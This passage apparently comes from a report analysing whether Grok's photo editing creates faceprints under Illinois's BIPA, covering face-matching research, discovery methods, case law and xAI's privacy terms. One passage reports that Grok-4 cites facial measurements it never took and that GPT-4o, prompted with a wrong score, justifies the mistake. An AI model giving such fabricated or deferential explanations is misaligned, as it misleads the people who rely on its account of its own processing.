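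The test covered only models that anyone can download, because the licences prevented the researchers from sending the photos to commercial services. Those models are now old and small compared with the leading chatbots, so their scores are a poor guide to what Grok can do today.

Comparing embeddings tests a model without relying on a chatbot's answers. Sony and colleagues compared embeddings of 250,000 photos of 50,000 people, setting each model's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. AdaFace, a face-recognition model, identified 99% of true matches. The best general model, BLIP-2, identified 50%, and CLIP identified 31%. The general models did much worse than AdaFace in this test, but still far better than chance.

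Some of that success may come from features other than the face. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop to include hair, ears and shoulders, one version of CLIP found 82% of the true matches in the LFW photos, up from 65%. A model might link two photos because the person has the same haircut in both.

Sony and colleagues also tested Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025, on 4,000 pairs of faces that were especially hard for AdaFace. Half the pairs showed the same person, and half showed different people whom AdaFace had scored as similar. Grok-4 judged 59% of the pairs correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o about three-quarters. AdaFace scored 42%, but because the researchers had chosen pairs that were hard for it, the result doesn't show that Grok-4 is better at recognising faces.

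Grok-4 was right about 91% of the pairs that showed the same person but only 26% of those that showed different people, wrongly answering "same person" for about three-quarters of the latter. It showed only a little ability to tell people apart on these pairs. Newer versions may do better, and xAI's guide to sending pictures to Grok now uses Grok 4.7 as its example.

Naming a face, unlike matching two photos, requires a model to have learned whose face it is. Rubab and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photos with its embeddings of 500 names. The correct name ranked first 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. CLIP wasn't trained for face recognition, but its training data from the web included photos of these people alongside their names.

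CLIP did much worse with people who were less photographed. On another set of photos, it correctly named the person in 87% of pictures when the set held more than 50 images of them, and in 16% when it held only one. An ordinary Grok user with few captioned photos online would probably fall near or below the bottom of that range.

*Mandela-Bench* (2026) found that newer chatbots also recognise many well-known images, some of them of people, with rates of 77% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 78% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 81% for the Chinese model Kimi K3. These figures aren't face recognition scores, because a model may know a famous photograph without being able to recognise the same person in a new one. Refusals can make a chatbot seem less able to identify people than it is, because companies train some chatbots not to name people in photos even if they have the information.

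### What would show whether Grok makes a faceprint

The most direct evidence would be the code that runs when a user uploads a selfie. An expert could list every model the servers load for an edit and look for a face detector, a landmark finder, a step that makes small aligned crops of faces, or a network such as ArcFace. The expert would also have to check that the code runs, because a face recognition network in a training folder might do no more than PixelSmile's did.

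Logs could confirm the sequence for a particular photo. With xAI's cooperation or under a court order, someone could upload a test selfie and trace which programs received it, what each one produced and where the results went. The test should include the moderation filters, and it should cover both a question about a photo and an edit, since the two may use different models.

If the code included a face recognition network, the expert could switch it off and repeat the same edits. If the edited faces then looked much less like the person in the photograph, that would suggest Grok had been using the faceprint to draw them. If the likeness stayed the same, the network might serve another purpose, such as filtering.

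Checking whether xAI stores faceprints requires a separate search. A table that links account numbers to lists of 512 numbers would be strong evidence that it does, but faceprints could also be in a backup or a temporary store. Chatbot services often briefly keep the numbers they have computed from earlier messages, to avoid recomputing them when the user asks a follow-up question. Those numbers might include a selfie's ordinary embeddings. Records of when the servers write and delete such data would show how long they keep it.

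Padilla and Wilson can't learn much of this by using Grok. If Grok recognised a user in a new photo, it might be relying on an old selfie in the chat history rather than a stored faceprint. Deleting the history first would be a better test, though the deletion may not take effect everywhere at once. A likeness that survives many edits would hint at a stored profile like those Phota Labs makes, but a very good image editor without such a profile could produce the same result.

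Asking Grok how it processed the photo would be even less useful, because a language model can write plausible measurements without having taken any. In an explanation that Sony and colleagues reproduce, Grok-4 compared two faces by citing a distance between the eyes of 30–35% of the face's width and a "nasal index" of 0.6–0.7. A plaintiff might be tempted to quote such an explanation because it reads like a record of facial measurements.

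The same researchers showed that a prompt can easily sway such explanations. They gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of photographs that AdaFace had wrongly matched as the same person. When they asked a neutral question, GPT-4o got all 50 right. When they gave it AdaFace's score and asked it to explain the match, it got only six right, and often justified AdaFace's mistake by citing similar facial proportions.

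A more reliable experiment would test the embeddings themselves. An expert could put several photos each of many people through Grok's vision encoder and calculate whether the embeddings were more similar for photos of the same person than for photos of different people. The photos should be tightly cropped so that hair and clothing don't affect the results, and the people should be varied. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judged 77% of photo pairs showing white people but only 60% of those showing Black people, so results from a narrow sample could easily be misleading.

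Even then, the two sides could disagree about what the expert had found. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier paper by Rubab, Tong and Ross, comparing embeddings from one general model with those from another led to the wrong people. After the researchers applied a simple mathematical conversion, the examples they show led to the right people. If an expert needed a similar conversion to match faces using Grok's embeddings, xAI could object that the expert had built the face recognition system. The plaintiffs could answer that the conversion adds no information about the person, as Rubab and colleagues say of theirs, so the identifying detail was already in the numbers Grok computed, even if xAI never used it to identify anyone.

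## Whether that processing is a "scan of face geometry"

BIPA does not define "scan" or "geometry", so judges have had to decide which software performs a "scan of face geometry". They have done so for photo tagging, video filters and nudity screening, but there is no known ruling on a chatbot's photo edits.

### The definitions and the exclusion of photographs

Section 10 of the Illinois act (*740 ILCS 14/10*) limits biometric identifiers to a short, closed list, and the only entry that could cover Grok's edits is a "scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, written signatures, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour, among other things. The act's second category, biometric information, can take any form but must be based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone. It also excludes information derived from anything on the excluded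 list.

These exclusions seem to give xAI an easy defence. A selfie is a photograph, and Grok derives its numbers from the selfie.

Google tried this defence in *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), in the federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois. Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account, but a friend took about eleven photos of her on an Android phone that uploaded them automatically. She alleged that Google located her face in each photo, built a template of its distinct measurements and used the template to find other pictures of her. Joseph Weiss, who had an account, made the same allegation about some 21 photos of himself.

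Google argued that a face scan counts only if a company takes it from the person directly. Judge Edmond Chang disagreed, because the definition of a biometric identifier lists kinds of measurement without saying how a company must take them. A fingerprint, for example, is a fingerprint whether it is in ink or in a digital file. Only the definition of biometric information mentions derived information, and Chang refused to read that language into the definition of an identifier. On this reading, the exclusion for photographs means only that a picture of a face is not itself a scan of that face. Chang wrote that Google would not have violated the act if it had stored the photos without measuring anyone's face.

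Google won the case in December 2018, but for a different reason. According to Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds*, the court found that the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of injury that a federal lawsuit requires.

Other judges have read the photograph exclusion as Chang did. Clearview AI allegedly copied more than three billion pictures of faces from the internet and extracted biometric data from them. It also relied on the exclusion, but a federal judge in Illinois rejected the defence, Inside Privacy reported. An Illinois state judge had reached the same conclusion in a separate suit against Clearview in 2021. By 2024, X Corp. no longer disputed that a company could take a scan of face geometry from a photograph.

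The exclusion still means Wilson and Padilla have to show that Grok's processing is a "scan of face geometry". If it isn't, the two men can't call Grok's embeddings biometric information instead, because biometric information has to be based on an identifier and can't be derived from photographs.

### Whether a neural network measures geometry

When Illinois passed the act in 2008, face recognition software typically worked from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Modern networks produce learned numbers instead. Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, in *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action*, suggest that plaintiffs will therefore struggle to prove that such software scans geometry at all. They write for companies that face these suits, but the two sides' experts also disagreed on this point in a class action over Facebook's photo tagging. In 2018 a federal judge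 in California left the question for a jury, and Facebook settled before a jury could answer it.

A strict reading would, oddly, exempt ArcFace and most other current face recognition systems while covering cruder programs that measure the distance between the eyes. Chang's reasoning in *Rivera* also counts against that reading, since the definition doesn't specify a method of measurement.

But the word "geometry" has to exclude something, since the legislature did not write "any data taken from a face". Grok's ordinary embeddings may record lighting, colour and background along with the shape of a face. Google pointed out in *Rivera* that legislators had dropped the words "facial recognition" from an earlier draft. Chang gave this little weight because nobody had recorded the reason for the change, and the draft phrase, "records or scans of facial recognition", was barely grammatical.

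Courts have split over software that analyses faces for purposes other than recognition. Maatman and colleagues list two suits over virtual try-on tools, against the cosmetics companies Aveda and Estée Lauder, that judges dismissed at the start. Other judges allowed suits to proceed against a CVS tool that checked passport photos against US government rules and a camera system that screened for fevers and missing face masks. A court could rule either way on a photo editor.

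### Whether a scan must be able to identify someone

The main dispute is whether a scan of face geometry counts as a biometric identifier if nobody could use it to identify the person. Plaintiffs point out that the words "used to identify an individual" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of a biometric identifier. Judges usually assume that a legislature intends a difference when it includes a phrase in one definition and omits it from another. On that reading, every scan of face geometry is covered, even if it can't identify anyone.

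Companies argue that a scan must be able to identify someone to count, because the statute calls it an "identifier". The fullest statement of this argument is in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court reasoned that an identifier is something that identifies, and that everything on the statute's list is unique to one person. It also noted that section 15(e) requires companies to protect biometric data as they protect "other confidential and sensitive information", which the act defines as information that can uniquely identify someone.

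The Ninth Circuit interpreted "biometric identifier" using a principle from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bond v. United States*. In that case, a woman had spread chemicals on a rival's door knob and mailbox, giving the rival a rash. The chemicals met the literal definition of a "chemical weapon", but the Supreme Court refused to stretch the term that far from its ordinary meaning.

The act's purpose supports arguments on both sides. In *Martell v. X Corp.*, the case about X's image hashes, Judge Sunil Harjani asked how a company could notify people and get their consent if its scan could not identify them. This objection is weak for selfies, because a chatbot can show a notice to the person uploading the photo. The legislature was also worried that people cannot replace a leaked biometric. That risk depends on what a thief could do with the data, regardless of how the company plans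 to use it.

Most of the courts that have addressed the issue require some ability to identify a person, but they have generally not required a company to have used that ability. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a suit over the Photos app, Apple argued it did not use its face scans to identify anyone, but a federal judge in southern Illinois held that the act applied if the scans could identify someone. An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but the Ninth Circuit called the reasoning "particularly persuasive". Under this rule, a shop that takes a customer's fingerprint and never checks it against anything has still collected a biometric identifier.

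That leaves open who must be able to make the identification. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) reports that after *Zellmer*, some trial judges required that the company that collected the data be able to do it. Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could. Under the narrower rule, a company could scan a stranger's face without knowing the person's name, pass the scan to a data broker that does know it, and have no obligations to that person.

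The trial judge in *G.T. v. Samsung* took a narrow view. Samsung's gallery app grouped pictures of the same face, but the phone's owner had to supply the name. Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* explains that the judge found that grouping unnamed faces did not show that the app could identify anyone. This is technically debatable, because most of the difficulty in face recognition is in sorting photos by person, not in adding names.

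### *Martell* and the image hashes

Mark Martell uploaded a photo of himself to X, which screened it for nudity and other objectionable content with a Microsoft program called PhotoDNA. The program reduces a picture to a code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of other pictures to find copies. Martell argued that making a unique hash of a picture with a face in it required scanning the face.

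In *Martell v. X Corp.*, Judge Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint in June 2024. Martell had alleged no facts showing that PhotoDNA treated the face differently from the rest of the picture, so the hash could have been a record of the whole photo. He also hadn't alleged that anyone could use the hash to identify him, which Harjani considered essential.

The opinion is somewhat inconsistent about what identification requires. Harjani wrote that an identifier is something that "can be used to identify a person", but also faulted Martell for not alleging that PhotoDNA "uses facial geometry to identify individuals". xAI might quote the second passage to argue that the data must actually be used to identify someone. X's lawyers described the ruling more modestly in Latham's *Winning Dismissal for X Corp* (2024), saying it confirmed that data must be capable of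 identifying a person.

*Martell* is a difficult precedent for the Grok plaintiffs because a general image encoder, like PhotoDNA, processes the whole photo. But PhotoDNA only has to find copies of a picture, while Grok has to draw the same person again, possibly in different clothes or from a different angle.

### *Zellmer* and the face signatures

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature cropped and straightened each face it found, then computed a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition. Facebook deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

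The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2024. A product manager had sworn that the numbers in a face signature did not correspond to facial features or the distances between them, and that nobody could reconstruct a face from them. Zellmer replied that a signature could be used to predict a person's age and gender. The judges answered that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and noted that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. They concluded that he had no evidence that a face signature could identify him.

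The result depended heavily on the fact that Zellmer was not a Facebook user. Facebook computed signatures to recognise people and could suggest a name when it had a template to compare, but it had no template for Zellmer. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised the decision for blurring the difference between data that identifies someone and data that can be used to identify them, and warned that much biometric data does not identify anyone on its own.

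The evidence about working backwards from a faceprint may also have been specific to that case. Rubab, Tong and Ross have since recovered some visible traits of people from faceprints made by other networks. A plaintiff who presented such research might at least create a factual dispute, which Zellmer failed to do.

The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers who appeared in users' photos. The appeals court disagreed on this point because the act protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data. If Grok's processing counts as a face scan, the act also protects friends in an uploaded group photo.

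### *Delgado* and the voice recordings

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta over dictation, voice messages and calls, alleging that it had taken her voiceprint. Meta replied that it had only recordings. In 2024 Judge Susan Illston, of the federal court in northern California, let the central claims proceed. According to Courthouse News, Illston held that plaintiffs had to allege only that collecting their data had made Meta capable of identifying them, not that Meta had used the data to do so.

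That ruling made Meta's technical abilities a proper subject for discovery. Meta wanted to answer questions only about technology it had "set up" to process Illinois users' voices. In a January 2025 order in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal.), Judge Illston rejected that limit and told Meta to give fuller answers. A similar order in a Grok case could require xAI to disclose face recognition tools that it owns but says it doesn't use on selfies.

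Illston denied Meta summary judgment in May 2026, in a decision unsealed the following month, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate which records belong to the same person. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* adds that Illston rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, in which someone supplies a voice sample under their name. The judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Whether Meta could identify Delgado remains a disputed fact, so Meta has not lost the case.

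*Delgado* is probably the most useful of these decisions for Wilson and Padilla, but its reasoning doesn't apply as easily to pictures, because the act expressly excludes photographs and doesn't mention voice recordings. A judge might accept that a stored recording plus matching technology amounts to a voiceprint but reject the same argument for a stored selfie.

### The Messenger filters and Siri

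In September 2024, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in southern Illinois refused to dismiss two Illinois families' suit over Meta's Messenger apps, which had let people wear virtual bunny ears or cat whiskers during video calls. *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning that a generic oval template would often put the ears in the wrong place, so the software had to locate the parts of each user's own face. She considered the resulting map "intrinsically unique" and thought it could plausibly identify the user.

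The technology doesn't fully support the second half of that reasoning. A recognition system locates landmarks only to prepare for computing a faceprint, and knowing where someone's eyes and nose are in a video frame doesn't necessarily reveal who they are. But Rosenstengel had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations at that stage, and Meta can still contest them with evidence.

Rosenstengel's ruling of 20 February 2026 held that Illinois law governed the case, even though Meta's terms called for California law, but did not decide whether the filters scanned face geometry. She reasoned that California law would gut an important Illinois privacy statute, according to Swift's *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks* (2026). In May she allowed Meta to ask the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, to review that decision. She acknowledged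 that the appeals court's precedents conflict, Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026) reports. A win for Meta would probably end the case without any ruling on face geometry.

A state court case about Apple's Siri involves technology closer to a chatbot's. Siri turns speech into lists of numbers called feature vectors to work out the words. The plaintiffs allege that those vectors can also identify the speaker. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that the judge found this plausible and certified a class, even though some users had never turned on Siri's optional features. The Grok plaintiffs can similarly argue that embeddings computed to edit a picture can also identify the person in it, though they, like the Siri plaintiffs, would eventually have to prove it.

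### Which rulings an Illinois judge must follow

None of these rulings binds a federal judge in Illinois hearing a Grok case. BIPA is a state law, so the Illinois Supreme Court has the final say on what it means. If that court hasn't decided a question, the federal judge tries to predict how it would rule, and usually gives weight to decisions by the state's appeals courts. The judge must also follow the Seventh Circuit's reading of the act unless later Illinois decisions undermine it.

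*Martell* and the Messenger ruling came from Illinois trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other trial judges. Williams points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that *Zellmer* came from an appeals court with no authority over Illinois. *Zellmer* would bind the trial judge only if a Grok case moved to a federal court in the western states. *Delgado* came from a California trial judge. An Illinois judge can borrow from any of these rulings, and Ferrero notes that the state's supreme court or legislature could still replace the Ninth Circuit's test.

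Harjani's view is especially important because he is also hearing *Adams v. Google*, the suit over Gemini's photo editing. He has already held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and he is likely to start from that holding in *Adams*.

### How much technical detail a complaint needs

To survive a motion to dismiss in federal court, a complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, and bare conclusions don't count. This is difficult for people suing over software, because they have to supply those facts before discovery.

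Rivera met the standard by describing how Google found her face, traced its contours and built a template. In *Martell*, Harjani also pointed to a suit against Onfido, whose software compares a selfie with an identity document. That plaintiff alleged that the software located both faces, extracted a faceprint from each and scored their similarity. A customer suing McDonald's described how its AI voice assistant extracted pitch, volume and duration, and alleged that the company used the data to identify individuals. Martell, by contrast, mainly asserted that a hash required a face scan.

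In a more recent case, Matthew Hooks sued Northwestern University and CloudSpotter Technologies, an event photography company, in 2025 over pictures taken at campus events. Judge Georgia Alexakis dismissed the suit on 17 April 2026 because Hooks had not adequately alleged that CloudSpotter's photo-sharing platform, SpotMyPhotos, collected biometric identifiers or biometric information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). Berg (2026) reported in *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now* that Hooks could try again with more detailed allegations.

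Suits over event photography can succeed at this stage and later ones. In early 2026, another Illinois federal judge certified a class of students suing GradImages, a graduation photography company. A core question in that case is whether the company used the same facial recognition process on everyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biometric Privacy Case Against GradImages to Proceed as Class* (2026).

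Padilla's reported allegation that Grok automatically locates facial features is more specific than Martell's, but his complaint would be stronger if it also explained why the result could identify him. He could cite published tests in which Grok-4 compared pairs of faces, xAI's statement that its editor preserves what users put in, and research on other editors that run ArcFace. This evidence wouldn't prove what happened to his selfie, but it would support his case better than the claim that any edit of a face must involve a scan, which has the same weakness as Martell's argument about hashes.

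### A selfie uploaded for a headshot

Suppose an Illinois user signs in to Grok, uploads a selfie and asks for a professional headshot. Whether the act applies depends on how a court reads "scan of face geometry" and on what Grok computes. In the table, a faceprint from a network such as ArcFace counts as face geometry, an assumption xAI could dispute.

| What the court requires | If Grok computes a faceprint | If Grok uses only general embeddings |
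|---|---|---|
| Any scan of face geometry | Strong claim | Depends on whether the embeddings are geometry |
| Data that anyone could use to identify the user | Strong claim | Also depends on how well the embeddings distinguish people |
| Data that xAI itself could use to identify the user | Strong claim if xAI can link the faceprint to a name | Needs both a link to a name and embeddings that distinguish people |
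| Actual use of the data to identify the user | No claim unless xAI matched the face to a person | No claim unless xAI matched the face to a person |

*Martell* and *Zellmer* reject the broadest reading of "scan of face geometry," but *Hazlitt* and *Delgado* don't require that the data actually be used to identify anyone. A judge in a Grok case will therefore probably ask whether someone could identify the user from the data, and may ask whether xAI itself could.

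The user's account might supply the name. Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected* explains that the Messenger plaintiffs' names and face geometry were allegedly linked when they set up their accounts, and Rosenstengel thought that was enough for the case to proceed. Illston also relied on account links in *Delgado*. A Grok user who signs in with an email address or an X profile is much less anonymous to xAI than Zellmer was to Facebook.

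xAI can answer that the account identifies the user with or without a face scan. If the same person uploaded a picture of a dog, xAI would know just as well who had sent it, and nobody would call the dog's embeddings a biometric identifier. Nor does an account show whose face is in a photo, since people upload pictures of their friends. Martell had also uploaded his own photo to a social network, and Harjani did not treat that as making up for what the hash lacked.

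xAI has the better of this argument if the embeddings can't distinguish one face from another. If they can, the account link becomes much more important, because it attaches a name to data that could pick the same person out of other photos.

The numbers may exist for only a moment, but BIPA's consent rule applies when a company collects, captures or otherwise obtains a biometric identifier, and it sets no minimum time for keeping one. On a plain reading, the rule would apply even if xAI deleted a faceprint a second after capturing it. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left this question open in *Zellmer*, where Facebook had deleted the signatures almost at once. Quick deletion also helps a company argue that it could not have identified anyone, since a deleted faceprint can't be compared with a later photo.

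The plaintiffs might reply that xAI could keep the selfie and compute the numbers again at any time. Meta faced a similar theory in *Delgado* and objected that being able to create identifying data from a recording is different from having that data. The objection is stronger for photographs. If the law covered a stored selfie because software could someday extract a faceprint from it, it would cover almost every company that stores pictures of people, and the photograph exclusion would have very little effect.

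The plaintiffs' best argument is that to make a headshot that looks like the user, Grok must use information that distinguishes the user's face from other faces, whereas a filter that adds bunny ears only needs to locate the face. xAI can also infer from the account whose face it probably is. On this argument, the data could identify the user even if xAI never wanted to identify anyone.

xAI's best answer is that a photocopier also preserves a likeness. An ordinary image file stores a face as numbers, and face recognition software could identify the person from that file, yet the act treats it as a photograph. xAI can argue that Grok's embeddings are just another way of representing the whole picture while the software turns one photograph into another. The argument would lose most of its force if discovery showed that Grok isolates the face and runs a recognition network on it. If Grok uses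 only general embeddings, the plaintiffs will need expert tests showing that those numbers, unlike an ordinary image file, already separate one person's face from another's.

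## Notice, consent and deletion: what the law requires and what xAI told users

Even if a court finds that Grok scans the geometry of users' faces, xAI could still have complied with BIPA. The act allows companies to scan faces if they meet the conditions in Section 15, which require them to ask first and handle the results properly.

### The five duties, applied to a photo editor

Section 15 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) ties each duty to a different action. The table applies the duties to an image editor that computes a faceprint from an uploaded photo, assuming the faceprint counts as a biometric identifier.

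| Duty | What triggers it | What the company would have to show or do |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a), public policy | Possessing the faceprint | Link to a public schedule for destroying faceprints, and follow it |
| 15(b), notice and release | Collecting, capturing or otherwise obtaining it | Say in writing that it will take a faceprint, why and for how long, then get a signature |
| 15(c), no profiting | Selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from it | Avoid doing so, since no notice or signature can authorise it |
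| 15(d), disclosure | Passing it to someone else | Ask for consent to the disclosure, unless another exception applies |
| 15(e), security | Storing or sending it | Protect it, with nothing required on the screen |

Timing is the main difficulty with section 15(b). A chatbot may start processing a photo as soon as the user attaches it, so a notice shown with the finished picture would come too late. A compliant screen could say that Grok will scan the shape of the user's face, use the scan only to edit this photo and delete the scan within a day. The user would then tap a button to agree. xAI accepts users from the age of 13, and a parent or other legal representative may have to agree on a child's behalf.

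Besides requiring a policy, Section 15(a) requires a company to destroy the data once it has served its initial purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. If a user wants one headshot, the purpose arguably ends when they download it. xAI could answer that users often return to request changes, such as a different jacket, so the purpose lasts as long as the conversation does. Either way, a company would have to destroy many faceprints well before the three-year limit.

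Section 15(c) bans profiting from biometric data, with no exception for consent. It should not be read to cover subscriptions to a product that uses faceprints, though a plaintiff might argue this against xAI, because that reading would prohibit almost every paid service that uses biometrics, even for customers who had signed a release. The words "otherwise profit" come after "sell, lease, trade", which suggests that the legislature meant dealing in the data itself. Judge Freeman rejected a profit claim in the suit against Google over Flickr photos.

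A company can disclose biometric data if the person consents, even without a written release. It can also disclose the data to complete a financial transaction the person requested, to comply with a law, or to answer a warrant or subpoena. If xAI kept faceprints on another company's servers, plaintiffs might call that a disclosure.

Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with reasonable care by its industry's standards, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers and pass codes. Ordinary users can't check whether a company meets either requirement, so plaintiffs usually need discovery or a data breach to find out.

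### Possessing and collecting

Section 15(b) applies when a company obtains biometric data, while the other four duties apply once it has the data. A company that got a signed release from every user but never published a destruction schedule would comply with section 15(b) and breach section 15(a).

Illinois courts define both collecting and possessing in terms of control. The most important ruling on control for the Grok cases is *G.T. v. Samsung*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on 7 August 2026. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw as *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, the gallery app on Samsung's phones and tablets checked every saved picture for faces. When it found one, it allegedly measured features such as the spacing of the eyes and nose, built a template and used it to group pictures of the same person. The templates stayed in the device's memory. The plaintiffs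 said owners couldn't turn the feature off.

The plaintiffs argued that Samsung controlled the templates because it wrote the software and decided what the app collected and how the device stored it. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric data, but still ruled for Samsung. Possession means having control of something or holding it at one's disposal, and the Illinois Supreme Court had read "collect", "capture" and "obtain" to mean gaining control. Samsung controlled the app, but the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the templates left the plaintiffs' devices or that the company could open, change or use them.

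Earlier courts had disagreed about whether a company controls biometric data stored on users' phones. In *Hazlitt*, the suit over Apple's Photos app, a trial judge accepted that Apple controlled the faceprints because users could neither reach nor delete them. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), which concerned fingerprint and face unlocking, an Illinois appeals court held instead that the user captures the data and the phone is only a tool. The Seventh Circuit sided with *Barnett*, even though Apple's users could switch those features off and Samsung's users allegedly couldn't. A judge allowed the Photos class action to advance in June, and Apple will presumably cite the Seventh Circuit's ruling in that case.

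The judges compared the gallery app to a camera lucida, a prism that casts an image of a subject onto paper so an artist can trace it. An artist might fill a portfolio with accurate portraits this way, but the prism's maker would not possess them.

Grok doesn't fit that comparison because its users send their photos to xAI, which runs the editing software on servers it controls. xAI would hold any faceprint computed on those servers, at least until it deleted it.

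In another Seventh Circuit case about transmitted face data, William Clements alleges that Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses, scanned shoppers' faces and transmitted the data so that they could see themselves in different frames. The court revived the suit on 10 July 2026, according to DiCello Levitt (2026), one of the firms representing Clements. The appeal was about BIPA's exemption for health care data, so it didn't test whether Gunnar had control of the data.

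xAI could still argue that the user does the collecting. It has already tried this in Canada, where the federal privacy regulator investigated Grok's sexualised deepfakes. xAI submitted that the person who typed the prompt was the one collecting and using the information. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) rejected that, because xAI had built the tool, hosted it and received what users put into it. Canadian law covers any information about an identifiable person, so the finding says nothing about face geometry. But hosting was also what Samsung's case lacked, and an Illinois judge could easily reason the same way.

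*G.T. v. Samsung* also poses a problem for Padilla and Wilson. Samsung's customers could back up their photos to the company's cloud until September 2021, but the judges refused the plaintiffs' request to infer that the templates were uploaded too. They also gave little weight to a statement in Samsung's privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics. Proof that a selfie reached xAI's servers therefore won't establish that a faceprint existed there. The judges accepted that customers know much less than companies about how software works, but said plaintiffs could look to patents and other public disclosures before discovery.

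Control may also depend on where someone used Grok. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI runs the Grok website, the apps and the @Grok account on X, while X Corp. provides the chatbot built into X. In December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. The button sent people to the Grok website, so a user could move from X Corp.'s service to xAI's.

### What xAI told users about their photos

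At the start of 2025, xAI's privacy policy was the version dated 20 December 2024. In it, xAI (2024) listed photos among the "User Content" it collected and said it might train its models on that content. It said that, except in recruitment, it did "not aim to collect" biometric data or other sensitive information, and it asked users not to provide any.

In a list of frequently asked questions dated 12 May 2025, xAI (2025) told users that they could give Grok their photos to edit but, oddly, also asked them not to share personal or sensitive information in their questions.

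xAI has revised the privacy policy since then. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which a research centre at Stanford University published in December 2025, quoted a version that covered images, voice and video. It allowed xAI to use them to develop and improve its service, and to disclose them to contractors and related companies. A version from May 2026 again asked people not to put personal information in their prompts, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026) gives 11 October 2026 as the date of the latest version. The sentence about not aiming to collect biometric data may therefore not have been in force when Padilla or Wilson uploaded a photo.

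xAI had no need to mention face scans if Grok doesn't take them. But if it does, the sentence in the 2024 policy makes xAI's position worse, because xAI would have told users roughly the opposite of what was happening. The word "aim" wouldn't help xAI much, since Section 15(b) applies to a company that obtained biometric data even if it didn't set out to.

The 2024 policy let xAI keep personal information for as long as it had an "ongoing legitimate business need". In its 2025 questions and answers, xAI told users that they could keep data in their accounts for as long as they wished and that it would remove deleted conversations within 30 days. Users may need to delete uploaded files separately, as *Is Grok safe*, a consumer guide from Comparitech, warns that these stay on the server until the user deletes them.

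Those rules would be adequate for ordinary photos, which BIPA doesn't cover, but not for faceprints. Section 15(a) makes the company responsible for deletion, and someone who tries Grok once and forgets about it will never press delete. The 30-day promise also excluded conversations that xAI had de-identified and separated from the user's account. Removing a name from a faceprint does not make it anonymous, because software could still match it to another photo of the same person.

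The current terms of service may not require xAI to delete faceprints. They took their present form on 27 October 2026, under the company's newest name, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) promise to queue "User Content" for deletion on request, a process that may take up to 30 days. User Content means the user's inputs and Grok's outputs. A faceprint computed during processing is neither, so xAI could delete the selfie and the headshot, keep the faceprint and arguably still comply with its terms.

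Musk made a much broader promise in July 2026, after users found that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading far more of their files than it needed. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported Musk's promise that everything users had uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". If xAI deleted selfies too, it may hold little from before the summer. That would limit any continuing breach of section 15(a), but it wouldn't undo any scan xAI had already taken without a release. A single promise to delete also doesn't meet the section's requirement for a published retention schedule.

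In 2025 xAI said it might train its models on users' content unless they opted out in the settings. Opting out covered only new conversations, and in some regions people who used Grok without logging in could not opt out. The October 2026 terms keep the choice for logged-in users. If xAI trained a model on faceprints, section 15(b) would require it to name training as a purpose and get signed consent before collecting them. An opt-out setting does not meet the signature requirement.

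The 2024 policy also allowed xAI to hand over personal information in a merger or bankruptcy. Illinois passed BIPA because of worry that fingerprints collected by Pay By Touch would be handed over in this way. Section 15(c) bans the sale of biometric data even when the person has agreed to it, so a clause in a privacy policy could not override the ban.

### Whether asking for an edit counts as consent

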